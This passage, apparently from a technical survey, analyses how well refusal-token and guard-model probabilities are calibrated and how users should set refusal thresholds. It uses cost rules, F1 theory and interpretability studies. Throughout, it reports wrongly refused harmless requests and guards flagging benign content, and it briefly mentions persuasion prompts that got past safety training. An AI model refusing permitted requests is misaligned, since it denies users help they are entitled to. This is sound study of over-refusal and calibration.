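A refusal probability can be wrong even if training goes perfectly, because the training data record how labellers treated a set of requests, and a user may have different requests and standards.

### What a perfect learner would learn

The training loss described earlier for refusal tokens is the cross-entropy. For requests that a model cannot tell apart, this loss is smallest when the refusal probability equals $q$, the share of those requests marked [refuse] in the training data. The loss does not depend on whether those refusals were warranted.

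If the labellers refused every question about drug doses, a perfect learner would give all such questions a refusal probability of 1, including those from a hospital pharmacist. Random mistakes also shift the score. If labellers choose the wrong label 5% of the time, a request that always warrants refusal gets a score of 0.95, and a user who sets the threshold at 0.97 gets no refusals.

The mix of training examples also affects the score. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 refusals, 1,000 contrast prompts with answers and 200,000 ordinary replies. Refusals make up 4.7% of the examples, so a perfect learner's refusal probability averages 4.7% on this data. For a particular kind of request $x$, the odds of refusal are

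$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{N_{\text{refuse}}}{N_{\text{answer}}} \cdot \frac{f_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{f_{\text{answer}}(x)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of refused or answered examples, and $f(x)$ is the share of them that are of kind $x$. If 200 refused examples (2% of the refusals) and 201 answered examples (0.1% of the answers) are of the same kind, the score for that kind is about 0.50. If the developer shows the model every refusal twice, the score rises to 0.67, although neither the policy nor the requests have changed. The odds are also wrong if the share of refusals among users' requests differs from the share in the training data.

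Contrast prompts are less than 0.5% of this mix and barely affect the average, but they can change the scores of the requests they resemble. If the word "kill" appears in 300 refused requests, 10 ordinary ones and 50 contrast prompts, a model that uses only this word would give [refuse] a probability of 0.97 without the contrast prompts and 0.83 with them. With 500 contrast prompts, the probability would be 0.37. Jain and colleagues found that contrast prompts reduce wrong refusals, but the number a developer writes has little to do with how often users ask such questions.

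Real models also depart from the ideal because they memorise training labels. Almost every request in a large training set is unique and has a single label, so $q$ is either 0 or 1 for that exact text. A model can keep lowering its training loss by moving each probability closer to the label, and it may then also give extreme scores to requests it has not seen.

### Overconfidence after post-training

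Chat models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and often reason before replying. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pre-training and less closely after post-training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that pre-trained models are usually well calibrated, while post-trained models often give high confidence to right and wrong answers alike.

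Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a reward makes the successful ones more likely, gives a model no reason to keep its probabilities moderate. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If refusal is right for a share $q$ of some group of requests and the model refuses with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - q + (2q-1)\,p$$

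The average reward is linear in $p$, so it is highest when the model either always refuses or never does. When $q$ is 0.6, a model that refuses 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, and a model that always refuses gets 0.60. Under cross-entropy, the model that always refuses would have an unbounded loss on the 40% of cases it got wrong.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by teaching three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained the models on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation and tested them on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest. The table shows averages over the three models. ECE is calculated from the models' confidence in the label they chose, and the last row shows results for a remedy explained below.

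| Training | Accuracy, OpenAI Moderation | ECE, OpenAI Moderation | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 79.4% | 19.3% | 79.8% | 18.9% |
| Supervised, with cross-entropy | 86.5% | 4.2% | 83.0% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the remedy | 88.9% | 7.6% | 85.4% | 10.3% |

The models trained with reinforcement learning were more accurate but less well calibrated than those trained with supervision. A model with a confidence of 1 in every decision would have an ECE equal to its error rate. After reinforcement learning, the models erred on 11.5% of the OpenAI prompts and 15.4% of the XSTest prompts, and these rates almost exactly matched their ECEs. Their calibration was therefore better than that of the original models only because they made fewer errors, as Yaldiz and colleagues also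 conclude.

But the models trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned before deciding, while the supervised models learned to write the label immediately. Some of the difference in calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training method.

### After reasoning, the decision is a copy

Two further experiments suggest that reasoning matters a great deal. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 replies to each question from the original models and measured the probability of the token that stated the decision. That probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the replies, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the decision was right.

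They then took questions that a model had answered with a confidence close to 1 and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite label on another question. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new decision was again extremely close to 1. If the model had checked the borrowed reasoning against the question, its confidence should have dropped, because that reasoning was about a different question. Instead, the decision token repeated the conclusion of the reasoning before it.

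Reasoning can determine refusals in the same way. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave seven harmless requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and started its reasoning on each with an analysis that treated the request as harmful. The model refused all seven.

The model's uncertainty has not necessarily disappeared, but it is no longer in the token. If $r$ stands for a passage of reasoning, the overall chance that the model writes [refuse] is

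$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model decides to refuse in six out of ten attempts, and each time it is nearly certain whether to write [refuse] once it has finished reasoning. The overall chance of [refuse] is 0.6, but a user who reads the token's probability after one attempt sees a number close to 0 or 1. This would also explain why almost all the scores from the reasoning guard that Na tested were 0 or 1.

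Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the failure of reinforcement learning to a lack of calibrated replies to reinforce. The reward is a second obstacle because it depends only on the label. A reply with a well-calibrated probability gets the same reward as an overconfident reply with the same label.

The proposed remedy is to exclude the decision token from reinforcement learning and train it with cross-entropy. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen label if the decision was right, and equal probabilities for all the labels if it was wrong. A lower target for the wrong label would teach the model to write a decision that contradicted its own reasoning.

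The remedy reduced the ECE by about a third on both moderation datasets and kept the gains in accuracy. The choice of targets limits how much it can achieve. Suppose a model's decisions on some group of requests are right with probability $c$. With two labels, the average target for the chosen label is

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

When the model is right 80% of the time, its confidence should settle at 0.9, which is 10 percentage points too high. That is half the overconfidence of a model that is always certain.

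These results all come from one family of small models. The refusal token that Jain and colleagues trained resembles the supervised case, since the model learned it with cross-entropy and writes it before anything else. Its probability should therefore be more informative than that of a token written after several pages of reasoning.

### Alarming words and blank messages

To test how much a single alarming word can shift a score, Liu and colleagues gave six guard models a message containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". The table shows their results, converted to the probability of "unsafe", and how many times higher the odds of "unsafe" were for the second message.

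| Guard | Blank message | The word "unsafe" | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 8.0% | 17 times |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 16.5% | 18 times |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 46.9% | 8 times |
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 81.8% | 14 times |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 46.9% | 83.5% | 6 times |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 70.6% | 90.5% | 4 times |

A blank message contains no request, yet the guards' scores for it range from 0.5% to 70.6%. These scores reflect each guard's bias before it receives any content. With a threshold of 50%, Aegis-Guard-Defensive would flag a blank message.

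Liu and colleagues write that a single word can make many of the guards confidently predict "unsafe". However, only two of the six verdicts changed, because Aegis-Guard-Defensive already flagged the blank message and the other three guards stayed below 50%. WildGuard seems hardly to react, but its odds of "unsafe" rose more than those of either guard whose verdict changed. Its verdict stayed "safe" because its score started so low. One alarming word might be enough to change WildGuard's verdict on a message that it already scored as slightly suspicious.

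Users rarely send a one-word message, so the probe doesn't show how often such words cause errors in practice. Lek and colleagues found that the prompt influences a reply's score, and a second probe, with more realistic prompts, showed the same effect. Liu and colleagues paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with blank replies and used three versions of Llama Guard to score the replies. The average probability of "unsafe" was 37% to 38% after safe prompts and 71% to 84% after unsafe ones. When the prompt was blank too, Llama Guard 3's probability of "unsafe" was only 1.2%, so even a safe prompt raised its score for a reply with no content.

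The usual wording of refusals may encourage models to rely on such cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals in safety training data into a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Models trained only on the explanations made fewer wrong refusals and were about as safe. The paper concludes that the stock phrase teaches models to react to words such as "shoot" and "blow up". This is probably because the phrase is the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a certain word appears, whereas an explanation has to fit the request.

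A [refuse] token is also the same for every request, so it may have the same weakness. But the paper's results do not cover refusal tokens, and the contrast prompts in CoCoNot discourage shortcuts of this kind.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model may respond to surface cues even when it holds better information about the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this in the activations of several open models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

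At the end of the request, the model's internal representations of requests that it wrongly refused or accepted grouped by harmfulness, so the harmless requests it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the representations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same harmless requests lay closer to the harmful ones it refused. The probability of the reply's first token is computed at this second position. A refusal probability read there may therefore be similar for a rightly refused question about weapons and a wrongly refused one about photography, even if the model distinguished them a few tokens earlier.

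Clusters are only correlational evidence, because a model may contain information that it never uses. To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering the activations along the direction for harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the direction for refusal generally left it at "No".

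The second result is harder to interpret than the first, because "No" is also a typical word for refusing. A reader raised a related point in the comments on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and one of the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce refusal words. The model might have output "No" because it still represented the request as harmless or because the steering made that word more likely. The harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, since steering along it produced "Certainly".

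Attempts to repeat the test had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies. The initial figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 23%, but the effect disappeared in a rerun that matched steering strength and included a random direction for comparison.

Depth within the model matters as well as position. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the two directions are at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28, near the end of the computation. The same pattern appeared in five families of models. The output probabilities are computed after these layers, so they need not follow the model's estimate of harm, although similarity between directions does not by itself show what causes a refusal.

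#### What a refusal responds to

Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly which information affects refusals, using 42 pairs of matched requests and the open model OLMo-3 7B. The test copied part of the model's internal state from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. Copying 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the additional moral content seemed to make no difference to whether the model refused.

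This evidence is causal, but it comes from one model and few requests, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so it is hardly a typical chat model. In Llama 3.1 8B, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were inconclusive, and those for GPT-OSS-20B were only correlational. Whether a refusal score leaves out morally relevant information probably varies by model.

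#### Wrong refusals and right ones

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines wrong refusals of ordinary tasks with alarming content, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for these refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The wrongly refused requests lay among answered requests for the same task, such as translation, and did not form a separate group.

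A simple classifier trained on the activations could separate wrong refusals from right ones almost perfectly, even at the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that the classifier may have detected only a difference in wording, because the two sets of texts came from different datasets and used different words. Its accuracy therefore may not show that the activations encode which refusals are mistakes.

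### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A refusal probability also has to cover harmless requests that the model cannot answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, for example, one prompt might name a person who does not exist, and another a real person whose number is private. The model should answer the other two.

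In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were fairly similar, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction halfway between them. This is not separate evidence, because for two directions with cosine similarity $s$, that component is always $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$, which gives 0.92 for 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

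A classifier trained to detect safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The directions specific to each kind of refusal separated mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

A score that measures the general commitment to refuse may contain little information about the reason for refusing. If so, a developer who adjusted it for one kind of request would also change it for others. The model's last layers contain information about the reason, so separate category tokens could in principle use it.

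Most of this evidence is correlational. Steering did increase refusals, which shows that the directions can influence behaviour, but the effect varied widely between models. The prompts are also unusually clear-cut. Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. This excludes wrong and missed refusals, which matter most for calibration.

Other work suggests greater separation between reasons for refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found an angle of about 75 degrees between the direction for harmful requests and the direction for questions about the model itself in Gemma 2 9B, though they fitted each direction to very few prompts. The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also form two broad groups, one for safety and content policy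 and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests. The paper states that its interventions do not establish that these directions cause refusals.

### Reading the score from the refusal side

If rightly and wrongly refused requests produce the same internal refusal signal, they get the same score, and recalibrating the score cannot separate them. An internal signal that tracks harmfulness might be able to separate them.

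Some evidence suggests that such signals are useful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which harmfulness cluster its activations are closer to. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether a probability from the detector would be calibrated. Like a guard model, the detector covers only harm.

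A trained refusal token might track the true need to refuse more closely than experiments on ordinary chat models suggest, if its training labels reflect what the user wants. Cross-entropy training rewards a model for using any internal information that helps predict the label, including information about harmfulness and the reason for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova cite 2026 work by Alagharu and colleagues in which fine-tuning with category refusal tokens produced separable directions for the categories.

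## What happens when a user sets a threshold on a miscalibrated score?

When a user sets a threshold on a miscalibrated score, the balance of wrong and missed refusals usually differs from the one they wanted. The harm depends mostly on how wrong the score is near the threshold, and large errors elsewhere may do none. Measuring the harm requires knowing which threshold would be right for a calibrated score.

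### The right threshold for a calibrated score

For example, a pharmacy might have an online assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines and should refuse those that need a pharmacist's judgement. The pharmacy assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong refusal, which sends a customer to the pharmacist unnecessarily, and a loss of 9 to a missed refusal, which might lead someone to take the wrong dose. Correct decisions have a loss of 0.

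If refusal is warranted with probability $p$, refusing costs $1-p$ on average and answering costs $9p$. Refusing is cheaper when $9p > 1-p$, which means when $p$ is above 0.1. With $C_w$ for the cost of a wrong refusal and $C_m$ for the cost of a missed one, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. Under the rule, it can be right to refuse a request that probably deserves an answer. Elkan's example is a large credit card transaction, which a bank may reasonably decline even if it is most likely legitimate. By the same formula, a user who sets the threshold at 0.8 is acting as if a wrong refusal were four times as bad as a missed refusal.

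Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an older rule for systems that can decline to answer. Declining has the same cost, $C_r$, whether or not the answer would have been right, and a mistake has cost $C_e$. The system should decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds $C_r/C_e$. This rule suits refusals for lack of knowledge, because the customer leaves without an answer either way. With $C_r = 1$ and $C_e = 9$, the threshold is 0.11 instead of 0.10, since even a warranted refusal now has a cost of 1. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that declining must have a lower cost than a mistake, since otherwise the system should always answer.

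### How overconfidence shifts the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's model is overconfident, and the true chance that refusal is warranted is the score after temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. The value 2 is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that it is right for any refusal token. Halving the difference between the logits takes the square root of the odds, so for a raw score $s$,

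$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

A raw score of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the true odds are 3 and the true chance is 0.75. A raw score of 0.1 corresponds to a true chance of 0.25. The table applies the same calculation to five thresholds.

| Threshold the user wants | Cost of a missed refusal, relative to a wrong one | True chance above which the model refuses, if the user sets that number | Raw threshold the user needs |
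|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.988 |

If the pharmacy sets the threshold at 0.1, the model behaves as if a missed refusal were only three times as bad as a wrong one. It answers every request whose raw score is between 0.012 and 0.1, although the pharmacy would want it to refuse them all. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" might have a raw score of 0.05 and a true chance of 0.19 that it should be refused. The average loss is 1.68 if the model answers and 0.81 if it refuses.

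Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a general formula for this loss. When miscalibration leads to the wrong decision, the extra cost is

$$(C_w + C_m)\,\lvert p - T \rvert$$

and when the decision is still right, the extra cost is zero. For the ibuprofen question it is 10 × 0.087, or 0.87. The loss approaches 1.5 for requests that score just under 0.1.

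A more permissive user, who considers a wrong refusal nine times as bad as a missed one, would set the threshold at 0.9. The model would then refuse requests whose true chance of warranting refusal is between 0.75 and 0.9, which this user wanted it to answer. Overconfidence of this kind therefore makes the model too lenient for cautious users and too strict for permissive ones.

If a user sets the threshold at 0.5, recalibrating the score with a temperature doesn't change any verdicts, because it never moves a score across 0.5. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of their verdicts.

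Some products already let users set thresholds on raw scores. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) describe their guard platform, which applies a threshold to the softmax probability of "unsafe" and offers presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If its scores were overconfident in the way assumed here, the presets would act like thresholds of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on a calibrated score, so they would span about half the intended range.

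#### A low calibration error is a poor guide

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages over the whole scale, but miscalibration worsens a user's decisions only where the score and the true chance fall on different sides of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The ECE predicted very poorly how much users would gain from recalibration. An estimate that accounted for the threshold predicted the gain well, with an $r^2$ of 0.88.

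Hu's results show that the ECE can be a misleading way to choose a model. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, at 0.368. But OLMo missed 54.1% of harmful items and flagged 9.8% of harmless ones, while Llama missed 7.7% and flagged 84.8%. At the pharmacy's costs, the errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items would cost about 497 with OLMo and 154 with Llama. These figures use the models' default decisions, and a lower threshold might greatly reduce OLMo's total.

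### Saturated scores

Even if the scores rank requests perfectly, a threshold can be hard to use when most scores are close to 0 or 1, because equal changes in the threshold don't correspond to equal changes in the required difference between the logits. Raising $T$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases that difference by 2.2. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.4, and from 0.99 to 0.999 another 2.3.

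If a model's logit differences were spread evenly between −15 and 15, only 15% of requests would score between 0.1 and 0.9. Moving the threshold across that four-fifths of its range would affect only those requests. About 69% of requests would score below 0.01 or above 0.99. A user could raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and see little change, then raise it slightly further and see the refusal rate fall sharply.

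*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that many of the best thresholds for yes-or-no token probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because the models, especially the larger ones, often gave their chosen answer a very high probability.

Reasoning tends to make the problem worse, and the reasoning guard that Na tested is an extreme case. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (2025), a model's answer probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1 when it reasoned first, and thresholds then brought no significant improvement. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations but can reduce recall at low false positive rates.

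Setting the cutoff on the difference between the logits, instead of on the probability, spreads the crowded scores out again. This works only if the model gives those requests different logits and the software hasn't rounded the difference away. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 both round to 1.

### Two topics with the same score

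In the temperature example, all requests with the same score have the same chance of needing refusal. In practice, a score can be right on average but wrong for every topic. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to 100 questions about home remedies and 100 questions about children's doses, and that 20 of the first group and 80 of the second need refusal. Half of the 200 requests need refusal, so the score looks perfectly calibrated.

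No threshold can separate the two topics. With a threshold below 0.5, the model refuses all 200 requests, and with a threshold of 0.5 or above, it answers all of them, so it makes 100 mistakes either way. If it answered the questions about remedies and refused those about doses, it would make only 40.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term "grouping loss" for the variance of the true chances among requests with the same score. In this example it is 0.3², or 0.09. Ordinary recalibration cannot reduce it, because requests that share a score before recalibration still share one afterwards.

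The pharmacy would lose nothing here, because both topics are above its threshold of 0.1 and it would want the model to refuse all 200 requests. It would lose more from a smaller difference between topics if their true chances were on either side of 0.1. Suppose two equally common topics both scored 0.1 but had true chances of 0.02 and 0.18. The average loss per request would be 0.90 if the model refused everything or answered everything, but 0.50 if it answered the first topic and refused the second. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a given grouping loss can do the most damage when the average true chance equals the threshold.

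Avoiding this loss requires calibration within groups. The score must be calibrated separately for each group $g$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s(X) = s,\; G = g) = s$$

In the first example, a model that used only the topic would have to score the remedies at 0.2 and the doses at 0.8. The groups could also be languages or types of customer. A score that passes the test for one set of groups can fail it for another, so someone has to decide which groups to check.

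Users can get the same decisions by setting a separate threshold for each topic, such as 0.6 for remedies and 0.4 for doses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and argues for a separate threshold for each class. A refusal token for each category would help only if the categories match the groups whose scores are wrong.

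Hu also reports calibration error separately for harmful and harmless items, which resembles this test but measures something else. Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These groups are defined by the correct answer, which nobody knows when a request arrives. Even a perfectly calibrated score would appear miscalibrated within them, as it would on a dataset with only harmful prompts. The breakdown does show that Llama's main fault is flagging harmless content.

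### Thresholds that maximise F1

Developers who have no explicit costs often pick the threshold with the highest F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated scores this threshold is half of the best achievable F1. One can see why by writing $N_+$ for the number of requests that need refusal and $R$ for the number the model refuses:

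$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{N_+ + R}$$

Refusing one more request, with a chance $s$ of needing refusal, adds $2s$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is

$$T = \frac{F_1^{*}}{2}$$

where $F_1^{*}$ is the best F1 that any threshold can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for a calibrated score is never above 0.5.

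Together, the theorem and the cost rule show how heavily a developer who maximises F1 implicitly weights missed refusals against wrong ones. If the best F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 0.45 and a missed refusal counts 1.2 times as much as a wrong one. If the best F1 is 0.5, a missed refusal counts three times as much. Maximising F1 therefore gives missed refusals more weight when the model is weaker, whatever the user's priorities. It would produce the pharmacy's threshold of 0.1 only if the best achievable F1 were 0.2.

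When the goal is to maximize F1, the right decision for one request depends on the other requests in the batch, which is not true under the cost rule. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 should count as positive if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so a case would need a probability above 1/3 to count as positive.

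When a score carries no information, flagging everything maximises F1. When Lipton and colleagues tagged biomedical articles with subject terms and maximised the average F1 over all terms, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles. Something similar may have happened when Ding and colleagues tuned Llama Guard 3's threshold for the strict regime. Its F1 was 0.667 on both prompts and replies, exactly what it would get by flagging everything.

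#### Why 0.1 worked best for refusal tokens

The theorem adds to the evidence that the category tokens' probabilities in *Refusal Tokens* are too low. Jain and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.946 with a best threshold of 0.1, but if the probabilities had been calibrated, the best threshold at that F1 would have been about 0.47. Overconfidence like the pharmacy model's cannot explain the gap, because a temperature of 2 would lower the best raw threshold only from 0.47 to 0.45.

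In the experiment on temporal questions, which used a single refusal token, the best threshold was again 0.1. If the score were calibrated, this would imply a best F1 of about 0.2. The temporal model's best F1 was probably well above that, since even the model that Jain and colleagues trained without any refusals had an F1 of 0.644 on CoCoNot.

The threshold with the best F1 may be weak evidence about calibration. For the category tokens, Jain and colleagues tried only nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the lowest gave the best F1. F1 may also change so little over much of this range that the exact position of its peak matters little. With the single refusal token on CoCoNot, F1 was 0.940 under ordinary sampling and 0.938 at a threshold of 0.1, although the share of contrast prompts that the model refused rose from 13.3% to 22.8%.

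The theorem also assumes that the score is the whole probability that refusal is warranted, but each category token has only part of that probability. When Jain and colleagues added up the category probabilities, the best threshold was 0.6, again with an F1 of 0.946. The best threshold for a calibrated score never has to be above 0.5, so the sum seems slightly too high, while the individual probabilities seem too low.

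The labels used to choose the category thresholds are another weakness. To save computation, Jain and colleagues treated the model's token as its decision, and had a language model judge the full replies only after they had chosen the thresholds. A lower threshold doesn't help with a request that the model would have refused even after writing [respond]. They also chose the thresholds on the same test prompts they used to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

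Because of these problems, there is only weak evidence that the individual category probabilities are too low, and almost no evidence about whether a single refusal token's probability is well calibrated.

### Can users find the threshold by trial?

A user with labelled examples may not need a calibrated score, because they can try many thresholds and keep the best. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities can achieve the best possible F-measure (a family of measures that includes F1) with the right threshold. Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly.

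Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove a similar result for costs. If the true share of positives never falls as the score rises, some threshold on the raw score removes all the loss from miscalibration. A user also doesn't need accurate probabilities far from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a cutoff of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The pharmacy could therefore keep its overconfident model, find the raw threshold of 0.012 by trial, and get the decisions it wants.

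But finding a threshold by trial takes as much information as calibration does. To find 0.012, the pharmacy has to learn that about 10% of requests with that score need refusal. With 100 labelled requests near that score, the standard error of its estimate is 3 percentage points. If only 1% of its requests score in that range, then to get those 100 it would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen requests, or select requests by score before labelling. It would also have to try thresholds in small steps, since steps of 0.1 would skip 0.012.

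Small samples can produce badly wrong thresholds, especially when the user maximises F1. Lipton and colleagues describe this as a winner's curse, because the threshold that looks best among many may do so only by luck. They show that, for an uninformative score and a base rate $b$, a threshold that flags a single case can look better than the true optimum until the sample exceeds roughly $(1-b)/b^2$ cases. If 1% of requests need refusal, that is 9,900 labelled requests.

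Trying different thresholds also fails when the share of requests that warrant refusal falls at some point as the score rises. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 100 requests each, and refusal is warranted for 30, 5 and 90 of them. The middle group might be mostly harmless questions with alarming words, such as "What kills head lice?". The pharmacy should refuse the first and third groups and answer the second, for a total loss of 125. No threshold can do this, and the best one refuses everything, for a loss of 175. Replacing each score with the observed share would recalibrate the scores to 0.3, 0.05 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.1 would make the right decisions.

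If a score ranks requests poorly, neither trial and error nor ordinary recalibration is likely to help much. Even after Ding and colleagues tuned the thresholds for the loose regime, F1 on prompts was only 0.592 for WildGuard and 0.671 for Qwen3Guard. FlexGuard, which scores severity, reached 0.783 on the same prompts with the same labels, so a low base rate cannot explain the gap. WildGuard's F1 on replies fell sharply after tuning for the moderate regime, but that is probably a different problem. A threshold search that included the default decisions should have kept them, and an unlucky choice of examples is unlikely to explain the fall. The probabilities may not have matched the guard's written verdicts.

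Even a successful search finds the threshold for only one weighting of the possible errors. A user who weighs them differently has to search again, and many users of a chat assistant have no labelled examples to search with. With a calibrated score, they could calculate the threshold from their own weighting. Calibration also matters for systems that adjust the threshold from users' feedback. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which compares small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint, found that the model that ranked cases best had the worst calibration. It recommends choosing a model for its calibration, or recalibrating it, when the system adapts its threshold.

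The harm from a mistake can also differ from one request to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of the transaction, so the right threshold falls as the amount rises. The pharmacy might decide that a missed refusal is 99 times as bad as a needless one for a question about opioids, but equally bad for a question about vitamin C. The right thresholds would then be 0.01 for opioids and 0.5 for vitamin C. On the overconfident model's raw scores, the threshold for vitamin C would still be 0.5, but the one for opioids would be 0.0001.

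## Does a threshold keep its meaning when the traffic or the model changes?

A threshold often loses its meaning when the traffic or the model changes. The chance that a request scoring 0.9 should be refused depends on what users send, and the share of requests that reach 0.9 depends on the model. A pharmacy that found a good threshold by trial and error may need a new one if it changes models or its customers start sending different requests.

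### Correcting for a new base rate

The easiest change to correct for is a new base rate. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated on a test set with CoCoNot's mix of 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer. A company then uses it on traffic in which only 2% of requests need refusal. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds that a request with a given score needs refusal:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

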